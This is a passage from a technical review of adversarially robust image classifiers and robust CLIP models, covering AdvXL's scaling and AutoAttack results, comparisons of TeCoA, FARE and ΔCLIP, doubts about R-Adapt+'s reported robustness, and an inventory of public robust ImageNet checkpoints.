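| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The count of "pretraining images" includes repeats. A run of 256 million images uses each image 200 times if the dataset is ImageNet-1K, but only about 20 times if it is ImageNet-21K. The DataComp-1B run uses each image about four times.

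Only one pair of runs isolates the effect of the data. Adding ImageNet-21K to the training of ViT-L/16, with the same number of training images and the same compute, raised PGD-20 accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. Training three times as long on that dataset added another 2.2 points. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1K had also added 2.2 points.

These three changes account for 5.8 of the 15.7 points between the first row and the last. The other 9.9 come from runs that changed several things at once. No run replaces ImageNet-21K with web images while keeping the network and schedule fixed, so the table can't show how much of the final accuracy is due to a billion different images and how much to training a larger network for longer.

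The effects of model size, data and training length also seem to depend on each other. Going from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K but 2.2 on ImageNet-21K, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that larger networks need more data. Model size wasn't the only difference, however, because ViT-H/14 trained with two attack steps instead of one, and on ImageNet-21K its pretraining images were 84 pixels across instead of 112. The researchers also report diminishing gains from training ViT-L/16 longer on ImageNet-1K alone, but no sign of a plateau on the web data.

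The best architecture also changed with scale. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%, though it has about 50% more parameters, which may explain some of its lead. Swin, the design behind the previous record, was unsuitable for this recipe because its last stage uses windows of 7 × 7 positions, and a 112-pixel image has only 3 × 3 positions left at that stage.

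### The 71.0% result

To compare their models with earlier networks, Wang, Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ViT-H/14 and the larger ViT-g/14, using RobustBench's 5,000 images. Both models had their final training stage at 336 pixels. They also tested perturbations that AdvXL doesn't train on, with a Euclidean length of up to 2 or an L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1) of up to 75.

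| Network | Compute | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | Euclidean, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem, at 320 pixels | 1.8 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% | Not given | Not given |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The figure for ConvNeXt-L leaves out the standard training behind its starting weights.

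ViT-H/14 scores 69.8% here under AutoAttack, higher than its 68.2% under PGD-20 in the scaling table. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, but the network tested here had an extra stage of training on larger images, and robust accuracy tends to rise with image size up to a point.

ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much computation as Swin-L and is 11.4 points more robust, a difference of 570 images. It is 5.0 points more accurate on clean images, and the attack lowers its accuracy by 12.9 points, compared with 19.3 for Swin-L. ViT-g/14 took 60% more computation than ViT-H/14 but is only 1.2 points more robust. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training on the same number of images at full size and under strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation as their method.

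The paper lists ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, which appears to be a mistake, since that is the usual size of ViT-L. The weights file for *AdvXL-ViT-H14*, released by the same group, UCSC-VLAA, is 2.53 gigabytes, or about 632 million parameters at four bytes each.

The clean accuracy of 83.9% is unusual for a robust network. *VanillaBench* compared 30 robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench with 105 published results for standard networks. The most accurate robust network reached about 81.5% on clean images, below the median of 82.6% for standard networks. Both AdvXL networks exceed that median, although the best standard network in the comparison reached 91.0%.

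Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the 71.0%. RobustBench, the natural leaderboard for one, seems never to have listed the network. According to *VanillaBench*, the highest ImageNet score on RobustBench in July 2026 was 62.12%, for a Swin-L with MeanSparse, and the newest RobustBench model of any kind dated from 2024. That score is probably too high, because *VanillaBench* seems to use MeanSparse scores from before the adaptive attacks that RobustBench takes into account.

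Researchers who choose their models from the RobustBench leaderboard will therefore miss AdvXL. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L among its main networks and took 17 more from the leaderboard's top 24.

There is no particular reason to distrust the result, because AdvXL is ordinary adversarial training with no added component that might hide gradients, and its developers have released the weights and the script for the AutoAttack run. But they ran the evaluation themselves, and a search over more target classes could lower the figure.

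### Fine-tuned and adversarially trained versions of CLIP

AdvXL produces ImageNet classifiers, while other researchers want a robust version of CLIP for zero-shot use on any set of classes. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, start from OpenAI's CLIP and fine-tune its image encoder on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images.

TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, uses the class labels. It turns each of the 1,000 class names into text features and trains the image encoder so that an attacked image stays closest to the text for its own class. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, write this as the usual min-max objective:

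$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(p(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad p_c(x)=\frac{e^{\cos(f_\theta(x),\,g(t_c))}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\cos(f_\theta(x),\,g(t_{c'}))}}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the image encoder, $g(t_c)$ gives the text features for class $c$, and $\cos$ is the similarity between the two.

FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the clean image:

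$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

TeCoA trains the encoder only to distinguish ImageNet's classes, so the encoder may discard features that other tasks need. FARE is designed to preserve all of the encoder's features, but only on images like those in ImageNet.

In January 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues proposed ΔCLIP, which is adversarially trained from the start instead of fine-tuned. Its three-stage training uses DataComp-1B and a frozen text encoder, as AdvXL does, but half of the captions come from a captioning model instead of the web.

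| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Budget | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips.

Wang, Xie and colleagues then compared the three methods. They attacked 1,000 random images from each dataset with two 100-step runs of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other the DLR loss, and measured clean accuracy on the full datasets. The table shows the TeCoA and FARE models trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A contain photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers often misclassify, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. The last row averages nine datasets outside the ImageNet family, including Stanford Cars,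 Flowers and EuroSAT.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 38.4% / 12.4% | 58.0% / 12.2% | 77.0% / 66.8% |
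| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |
| Average of nine | 72.7% | 47.8% / 23.3% | 56.6% / 23.8% | 73.0% / 56.3% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack is 17.5 points higher than TeCoA's, far more than the sampling error of about three points on each figure. The two fine-tuned models, TeCoA and FARE, also have an advantage on ImageNet because they trained on its images, whereas ΔCLIP's accuracy there is zero-shot. On the nine other datasets, TeCoA loses an average of 25 points of clean accuracy relative to the original CLIP and FARE loses 16, while ΔCLIP loses none. The main exception is EuroSAT, where ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is 25 points below the original CLIP's and its accuracy under attack is lower than that of both fine-tuned models.

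Wang, Xie and colleagues think that short fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to it. The pattern fits this explanation, but ΔCLIP is also a larger network (H/14 instead of L/14), takes larger images as input and finishes training with perturbations of 8/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues do not compare networks of equal size, so the benefit of adversarial training from the start remains unknown.

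The attack uses at most two of AutoAttack's four parts. If it used the untargeted DLR loss, which is weaker on ImageNet than the nine-target version, the ΔCLIP figures may be a few points higher than full AutoAttack would give.

AdvXL's ViT-H/14 can be roughly compared with ΔCLIP because it has the same design and was also trained on 5.12 billion DataComp-1B images. Its robust accuracy is 69.8%, compared with 60.0% for ΔCLIP. Most of that gap also appears on clean images (83.9% compared with 74.8%), so AdvXL's fine-tuning on ImageNet probably explains much of it.

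A robust image encoder also makes the systems that use it more robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues built versions of LLaVA, which answers questions about images, on each encoder. Under attack at 4/255, accuracy on one set of questions was 0.3% with the original CLIP, about 31% with TeCoA or FARE, and 59.6% with ΔCLIP. They then trained LLaVA itself on attacked images. The strongest version of this training raised accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. Training on attacked images failed completely when LLaVA used the original CLIP.

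### Smaller budgets

Much of the work on robust vision-language models uses a perturbation budget of 1/255, as TeCoA's original experiments did. The test script for *AdvFLYP*, a publicly available robust CLIP model, runs ten PGD steps with a budget of 1, presumably meaning 1/255. The usual ImageNet limit is 4/255, four times as large, so scores at 1/255 are weak evidence of accuracy at that limit.

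The ΔCLIP tests include TeCoA and FARE models trained at 2/255. Both robust accuracy columns in this table are for attacks at 4/255, so the results for these models give some idea of how much robust accuracy remains when the attack is larger than the one used in training.

| Method and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
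| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 54.8% | 19.8% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 64.1% | 13.2% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |

Halving the perturbation budget used in training lowered ImageNet accuracy under attack by 6.8 points for TeCoA and by 18.0 points for FARE, which lost about half of its robust accuracy. I expect models trained at 1/255 to be even less robust. The advantage of the smaller budget is higher clean accuracy, which rose by 7 to 7.5 points on the nine other datasets.

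Dong and colleagues point to a different weakness in the fine-tuned models. TeCoA and FARE did poorly when attacked on broad categories instead of individual classes, for instance when the attack tried to stop a model from recognising a zebra as a member of the horse family. The altered images often fooled the models about the individual class too, especially at larger perturbation budgets. A CLIP model compares the image with a separate text for each category, so it can be fairly robust on "zebra" and still fail on the broader term.

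Their remedy is to attack and train at several levels at once, such as wolf, canine, mammal and animal, with less weight on the broader levels (1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 when there are four). They report better results than earlier methods on 15 datasets. This is relevant to the old argument about dog breeds, because confusing two broad categories is usually more harmful than confusing two classes within one.

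### A claim of 64% from 2,000 images

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, train and test at 4/255 and report a way to make CLIP robust with much less compute. They began by replacing parts of the original CLIP with the matching parts of a FARE model, starting at the input. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the first layer raised measured robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the next component, the first attention block, raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little. On Flowers, replacing deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy, which supports the idea that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet.

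In the FARE model, the first layer had learned to suppress fine detail, and the first attention block gave almost the same output for any image. Nie and colleagues therefore left CLIP's weights alone and imitated these two effects. Their method, R-Adapt, blurs the image slightly and replaces the output $h$ of the first attention block with

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

where $A$ is the same for every image. The simplest version takes $A$ from CLIP's own response to a plain white picture, with $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0$, and needs no training. Another version, R-Adapt+, adjusts $A$ using 2,000 attacked ImageNet images. Nie and colleagues report that it has 66.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 64.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

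That would put it above ΔCLIP, which took billions of images to train, and it would lose only 2.9 points to an attack that costs AdvXL's best network 12.9. There are good reasons to doubt the figure:

- The averages over 16 datasets that Nie and colleagues label as AutoAttack are identical to those they give for cross-entropy Auto-PGD alone.
- Plain PGD does more damage than that supposedly stronger attack, leaving R-Adapt+ with an average of 53.5% instead of 57.2%.
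- Their TeCoA model averages 49.6% on clean images and still has 48.4% under PGD at 4/255. In the ΔCLIP tests, the TeCoA model trained at the same budget fell from 47.8% to 23.3% on nine of the same 16 datasets.
- FAB, one of AutoAttack's parts, leaves the undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255, although other attacks reduce it to zero.

A larger budget should allow stronger attacks, so accuracy that hardly changes between budgets suggests that the attacks were not working properly. Differences between the two papers' datasets and settings may explain part of the discrepancy, but they are unlikely to explain why accuracy drops by 1 point in one paper and 24 in the other. Running all of AutoAttack on R-Adapt+, along with an attack designed for it, would test this with little effort.

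## Which robust models can be downloaded, 2017–2026

Most research on robust ImageNet networks uses checkpoints, or files of trained weights, published by other groups. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so few groups train their own large networks, and the rest are largely limited to studying published ones. *RobustBench* probably has the largest collection for L-infinity perturbations, with 29 robust ImageNet networks from 13 papers. At least 22 more are available elsewhere, including the two AdvXL networks that hold the accuracy record, though the oldest of the 22 have almost no robustness.

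| First released | Collection | Networks | Training budget | Parameters (millions) | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google, ensemble adversarial training | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | Probably up to 16/255 | 24 and 56 | Yes |
| 2018 | Adversarial Logit Pairing | ResNet-50 | Probably 16/255 | 26 | One network only |
| 2018–2019 | Feature denoising | ResNet-152 with and without denoising blocks | 16/255 | About 60 | Yes |
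| 2019 | MadryLab's robustness library | Two ResNet-50s | 4/255 and 8/255 | 26 | Yes |
| 2020 | Microsoft's robust-models-transfer | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, double-width ResNet-50 | Five, from 0.5/255 to 8/255 | 12 to 69 | Yes |
| 2022 | XCiT (Debenedetti and colleagues) | Three sizes | 4/255 | 26 to 104 | Yes |
| 2022 | Alibaba's EasyRobust | Swin-B | Probably 4/255 | 88 | Probably |
| 2023 | ARES (Liu and colleagues) | ResNet-101, ViT-B, two ConvNeXts, two Swins | 4/255 | 45 to 198 | Yes |
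| 2023 | ConvStem (Singh and colleagues) | Four ConvNeXts, two ViTs | 4/255 | 22 to 198 | Yes |
| 2020–2024 | Twelve other RobustBench entries | Seven use Swin | Probably 4/255 | Mostly under 200 | Yes |
| 2024 | AdvXL | ViT-H/14, ViT-g/14 | 4/255 | 632 and about 1,000 | Yes |

In 2020 there were still few robust ImageNet models to choose from. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) covered seven ImageNet defences, and only three used adversarial training: an ensemble-trained Inception v3, the Adversarial Logit Pairing network and the ResNet-152 with denoising blocks. None of these three was trained on untargeted multi-step attacks. The other four defences altered the image, for example with JPEG compression, before passing it to a standard network.

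Releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers test its claimed robustness. They were able to break the published Adversarial Logit Pairing network, but could not test the unreleased networks behind the paper's 27.9% figure.

The two ResNet-50s in MadryLab's library are still useful for comparison with older work, but the software is ageing. The newest entry in its *CHANGELOG* lists preliminary support for PyTorch 1.7, released in 2020. RobustBench provides the 4/255 network in a more convenient form but omits the 8/255 one.

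Microsoft's collection, which Salman and colleagues trained, contains more models than the three listed on RobustBench. In July 2023 Hadi Salman uploaded a copy to Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with 71 files under the permissive MIT licence. Most appear to be for Euclidean budgets. The 15 L-infinity networks seem to be the only public ImageNet series with the same design trained at several L-infinity budgets, so anyone studying how the training budget affects some other property of a network has to use ResNets from 2020.

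RobustBench lists the ConvNeXts and Swins from ARES, but not all of its networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* took a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B directly from ARES. The paper also reran the clean, PGD and AutoAttack tests on those two networks and on ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, using the same 1,000 images as Liu and colleagues, and confirmed the published figures.

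Wang, Li and colleagues have published the two largest AdvXL networks under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Their download page does not list the smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts from the scaling experiments, so nobody else can examine how the networks changed as model size and data grew.

### Robust versions of CLIP

Among the robust CLIP models, the FARE and TeCoA weights are probably public, since other groups have run experiments on these networks, although some of those groups may have trained their own copies. It is unclear whether the ΔCLIP weights are public.

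Xing (2026) published weights for AdvFLYP, a version of CLIP's ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on one million captioned images from LAION-400M. The file contains only part of the network, so users first load OpenAI's original CLIP and then replace the matching weights. According to the accompanying notes, AdvFLYP was tested on 14 datasets under one attack configuration, and its performance elsewhere is unknown. That attack apparently used a budget of 1/255, so AdvFLYP is not a substitute for a network trained at 4/255.

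### Is there a shortage?

The number of suitable networks falls quickly as a researcher's requirements become stricter. Of the 29 networks in RobustBench, three reuse the weights of other entries. Two are MeanSparse versions of a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, and the third, MixedNUTS, combines a robust Swin-L with what appears to be a standard ConvNeXt.

| Requirement | Networks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
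| Any robust ImageNet network on RobustBench | 29 | 13 |
| Trained separately from the other entries | 26 | 11 |
| Trained separately, with at least 50% robust accuracy, including AdvXL | 14 | 5 |
| A single network with more than 200 million parameters, including AdvXL | 2 | 1 |

The supply also depends on a few groups. Nine of the 26 separately trained networks come from two projects whose authors include RobustBench maintainers. Another four come from the robustness library and Microsoft's collection, which share some authors.

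Standard checkpoints are far more common than robust ones. MMClassification's *Model Zoo Summary*, the catalogue of one software library, lists 14 checkpoints for Swin, 12 for RepVGG and eight each for ViT, VGG and TinyViT. These and four less common designs account for 56 checkpoints, almost twice as many as RobustBench has for all designs, and the catalogue covers other designs as well. RobustBench has seven separately trained Swins, half the catalogue's number, but only three ViTs and no VGG.

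The supply of downloadable robust models is limited more by their size than by their number. The largest single networks on RobustBench are ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, with just under 200 million parameters. The next larger model in the inventory is AdvXL's ViT-H/14, with about 632 million. It also differs from those two networks in training data and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The best public series for studying size is probably the four ConvNeXts from Singh and colleagues, which range from 29 to 198 million parameters.

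Researchers who work on small images have more choice. The RobustBench collection has 75 robust CIFAR-10 networks for the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 38 for CIFAR-100. Some networks on the leaderboard are missing from the collection because their developers don't want them included or the maintainers have not yet added them. The gap is largest for CIFAR-10, for which *VanillaBench* counted 98 leaderboard entries, at least 22 more than the collection contains. For ImageNet, the leaderboard and the collection each have 30 entries, including a standard ResNet-50.

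The number of ImageNet networks grew quickly and then stopped growing. The table groups RobustBench's 29 networks by the year of their paper and gives average accuracies.

| Year | Networks added | Clean | AutoAttack or best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 4 | 60.3% | 31.2% |
| 2021 | 0 | – | – |
| 2022 | 5 | 72.6% | 41.5% |
| 2023 | 13 | 75.9% | 54.8% |
| 2024 | 6 | 77.3% | 53.6% |
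| 2025–2026 | 0 | – | – |

Almost half the collection comes from 2023. Half of the 2024 additions are the networks that reuse existing weights, so that year added only three new training runs. Robust ImageNet networks with under 100 million parameters are no longer generally scarce, but large networks, new networks and controlled series still are.

The RobustBench software fetches many of its networks from Google Drive, and the maintainers warn that automatic downloads may fail in the stable version. They recommend installing the latest code from GitHub instead. Users must obtain the ImageNet test images separately because of their licence.

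### How much clean accuracy the public networks lose

Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 73.1% and an average robust accuracy of 46.7% for its 30 ImageNet entries. Their clean accuracy is on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same or the closest standard architecture.

One of those 30 "robust" networks appears to be the standard ResNet-50 that RobustBench includes for comparison. The average clean accuracy of all 30 entries in the RobustBench collection is 73.12%, which matches the figure in *VanillaBench*. Without the standard network, the average is 73.01%. *VanillaBench* also reports one robust ImageNet network that is 0.39 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. RobustBench's measured accuracy for the standard ResNet-50, 76.52%, is also 0.39 points above the usual published figure of 76.13%.

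Removing the standard network raises the average loss of clean accuracy for the other 29 to

$$\frac{30 \times 8.52 + 0.39}{29} \approx 8.8 \text{ points}$$

Average robust accuracy rises to 48.3%. The ResNet-50 from Wong and colleagues' fast training loses the most, 20.5 points. The architectures match only approximately because some networks, such as those with a convolutional stem, have no published standard version, so Bunzel used the closest one.

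*VanillaBench* describes 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries as using no additional training data. This description is probably true only of the adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, for example, probably started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

The comparison omits AdvXL. The 30 RobustBench entries, none of which is an AdvXL network, have exactly the average clean accuracy the paper reports. Including AdvXL would overturn the paper's conclusion that no robust ImageNet network is as accurate on clean images as the median standard network.

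### Why large robust networks are scarce

Computation is the best-supported explanation. AdvXL's largest network took about 12 times as much computation as Swin-L. Wang, Li and colleagues thank Google's TPU Research Cloud, Google's research credits programme and the Center for AI Safety for computing support, and Open Philanthropy for a gift. The two largest public robust classifiers therefore depended partly on outside support.

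Training cost is a weaker explanation for the scarcity of small networks, since fast training takes only 12 hours for a ResNet-50. It also does not easily explain why RobustBench gained no ImageNet networks after 2024, since repeating the 2023 recipes should not have become more expensive.

Adversarial training on ImageNet is also still difficult, according to Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They report that the training loss can oscillate, which leads to overfitting, and they propose ways to reduce the problem. They also say that earlier attempts to use synthetic images brought limited improvements on ImageNet. Several of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench used generated images in training, so ImageNet researchers may have lacked a method that helped with smaller images.

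The loss of clean accuracy probably reduces demand, since few companies would give up almost nine points of accuracy on ordinary photographs to resist an attacker who knows the network's weights. This is an inference, because there seem to be no surveys of who uses these checkpoints. AdvXL's networks are much closer to typical standard networks in clean accuracy, but they are so large that they take a lot of compute to run.

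Robustness to small perturbations also does little to protect against more common problems such as fog, blur and noise. On RobustBench's separate ImageNet test for these problems, a double-width ResNet-50 trained for L-infinity robustness scores 36.1%, compared with 39.5% for a standard ResNet-50. DeiT-B, a vision transformer from a project on common image corruptions, scores 67.6% and has 81.4% clean accuracy. Someone who wants a more reliable classifier would do much better with DeiT-B.

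Most users are therefore probably researchers. RobustBench's maintainers mention uses such as transfer learning, interpreting what networks have learned and stabilizing the training of image generators. The documentation for MadryLab's *robustness* package lists research projects on image synthesis and on test data that differ from the training data. These projects need robust features, but many can use an older ResNet-50, so other groups have little reason to pay to train a larger network.

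Interest may also have moved to robust versions of CLIP. Much of the recent work, including ΔCLIP, AdvFLYP and R-Adapt, concerns zero-shot models, and RobustBench's ImageNet list includes no zero-shot models. New robust networks may therefore exist without appearing on that list, where most researchers look for them.

AdvXL's absence from RobustBench has no obvious technical cause, since its evaluation code already uses RobustBench's software. The long AutoAttack run may have discouraged a submission, or nobody may have asked for AdvXL to be added.

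### What a small set of models does to research

The study that took two networks from ARES is a good example of what researchers can and can't learn from the available checkpoints. It asked whether robust classifiers divide objects into categories as people do. The researchers used four robust networks, ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and created images on which two of them strongly disagreed. An image generator turned a list of 130 numbers $u$ into a picture $x(u)$, and a search adjusted the numbers to minimise

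$$L(u) = -\log p_1\big(A \mid x(u)\big) - \log p_2\big(B \mid x(u)\big)$$

Here $p_1(A \mid x(u))$ is the probability that the first network assigns to class $A$, such as lion, and $p_2(B \mid x(u))$ is the probability that the second assigns to class $B$, such as race car. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If the first is 0.9 but the second is 0.01, the loss is 4.71. The search therefore favours pictures that get a high lion probability from the first network and a high race car probability from the second.

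The researchers made 1,008 images this way and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes for each image they saw, with ten people judging each image. On the images designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks gave opposite answers on every image and each choice could match only one of them. A network that categorised objects as people do could still have scored much higher than the others, but none did. By comparison, the majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

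To see whether the result applied more widely, the researchers considered the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench in February 2025. They excluded seven that weren't independent of the four networks used to make the images. Two were ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, two were smaller versions of them, and three reused their weights. The remaining 17 agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of choices on average, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. All 17 also matched participants' choices significantly less often than predictions based on other people's choices could.

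The small selection does not undermine this main finding, because each of the 17 robust networks classifies these images differently from people, even if the networks are not independent of one another. But the selection does limit conclusions about why some networks are closer to people than others.

The 17 networks are also related to each other. Removing the same seven kinds of entry from the top 24 in the current RobustBench list leaves 17 networks from eight papers. Six come from Singh and colleagues, and three are XCiTs. The researchers had excluded ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B as smaller versions of networks they were already using. Applying the same rule within the 17 would have left about nine families.

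The researchers compared two measures of agreement with people against three properties of the networks: size, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant, but a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. Even before correcting for six comparisons, a correlation must be at least about 0.48 in either direction to reach the usual 5% threshold with 17 independent networks, and about 0.7 with nine. Even if all 17 were independent, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.31 would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.2.

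Pairs of the networks agreed on only 67.2% of the images on average, about as often as the networks agreed with people. This is some evidence that the networks are not near-copies of each other. But the average includes pairs from different papers, so agreement within each family could be much higher.

The researchers infer that further robustness gains on RobustBench should not be expected, by themselves, to bring networks closer to human judgments. The evidence is limited because the 17 networks range only from about 38% to 60% robust accuracy. AdvXL's 71.0% network would have extended that range considerably, but it was not on the leaderboard they used. Adding AdvXL would still not separate the effects of robustness, model size and web data, because both of its public networks are very large and trained on the same data.

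Other comparisons between public checkpoints have a similar problem. For example, a difference between the public ResNets and the newer Swins and ConvNeXts could come from the architecture, the training or both. The researchers acknowledge this and make no causal claims about differences between their models.

They also had only one checkpoint for each model, so they could not tell whether a result was typical of the design or due to chance in one training run. Distinguishing the two would require several networks trained the same way from different random starting points, and RobustBench's ImageNet list doesn't appear to contain even two.
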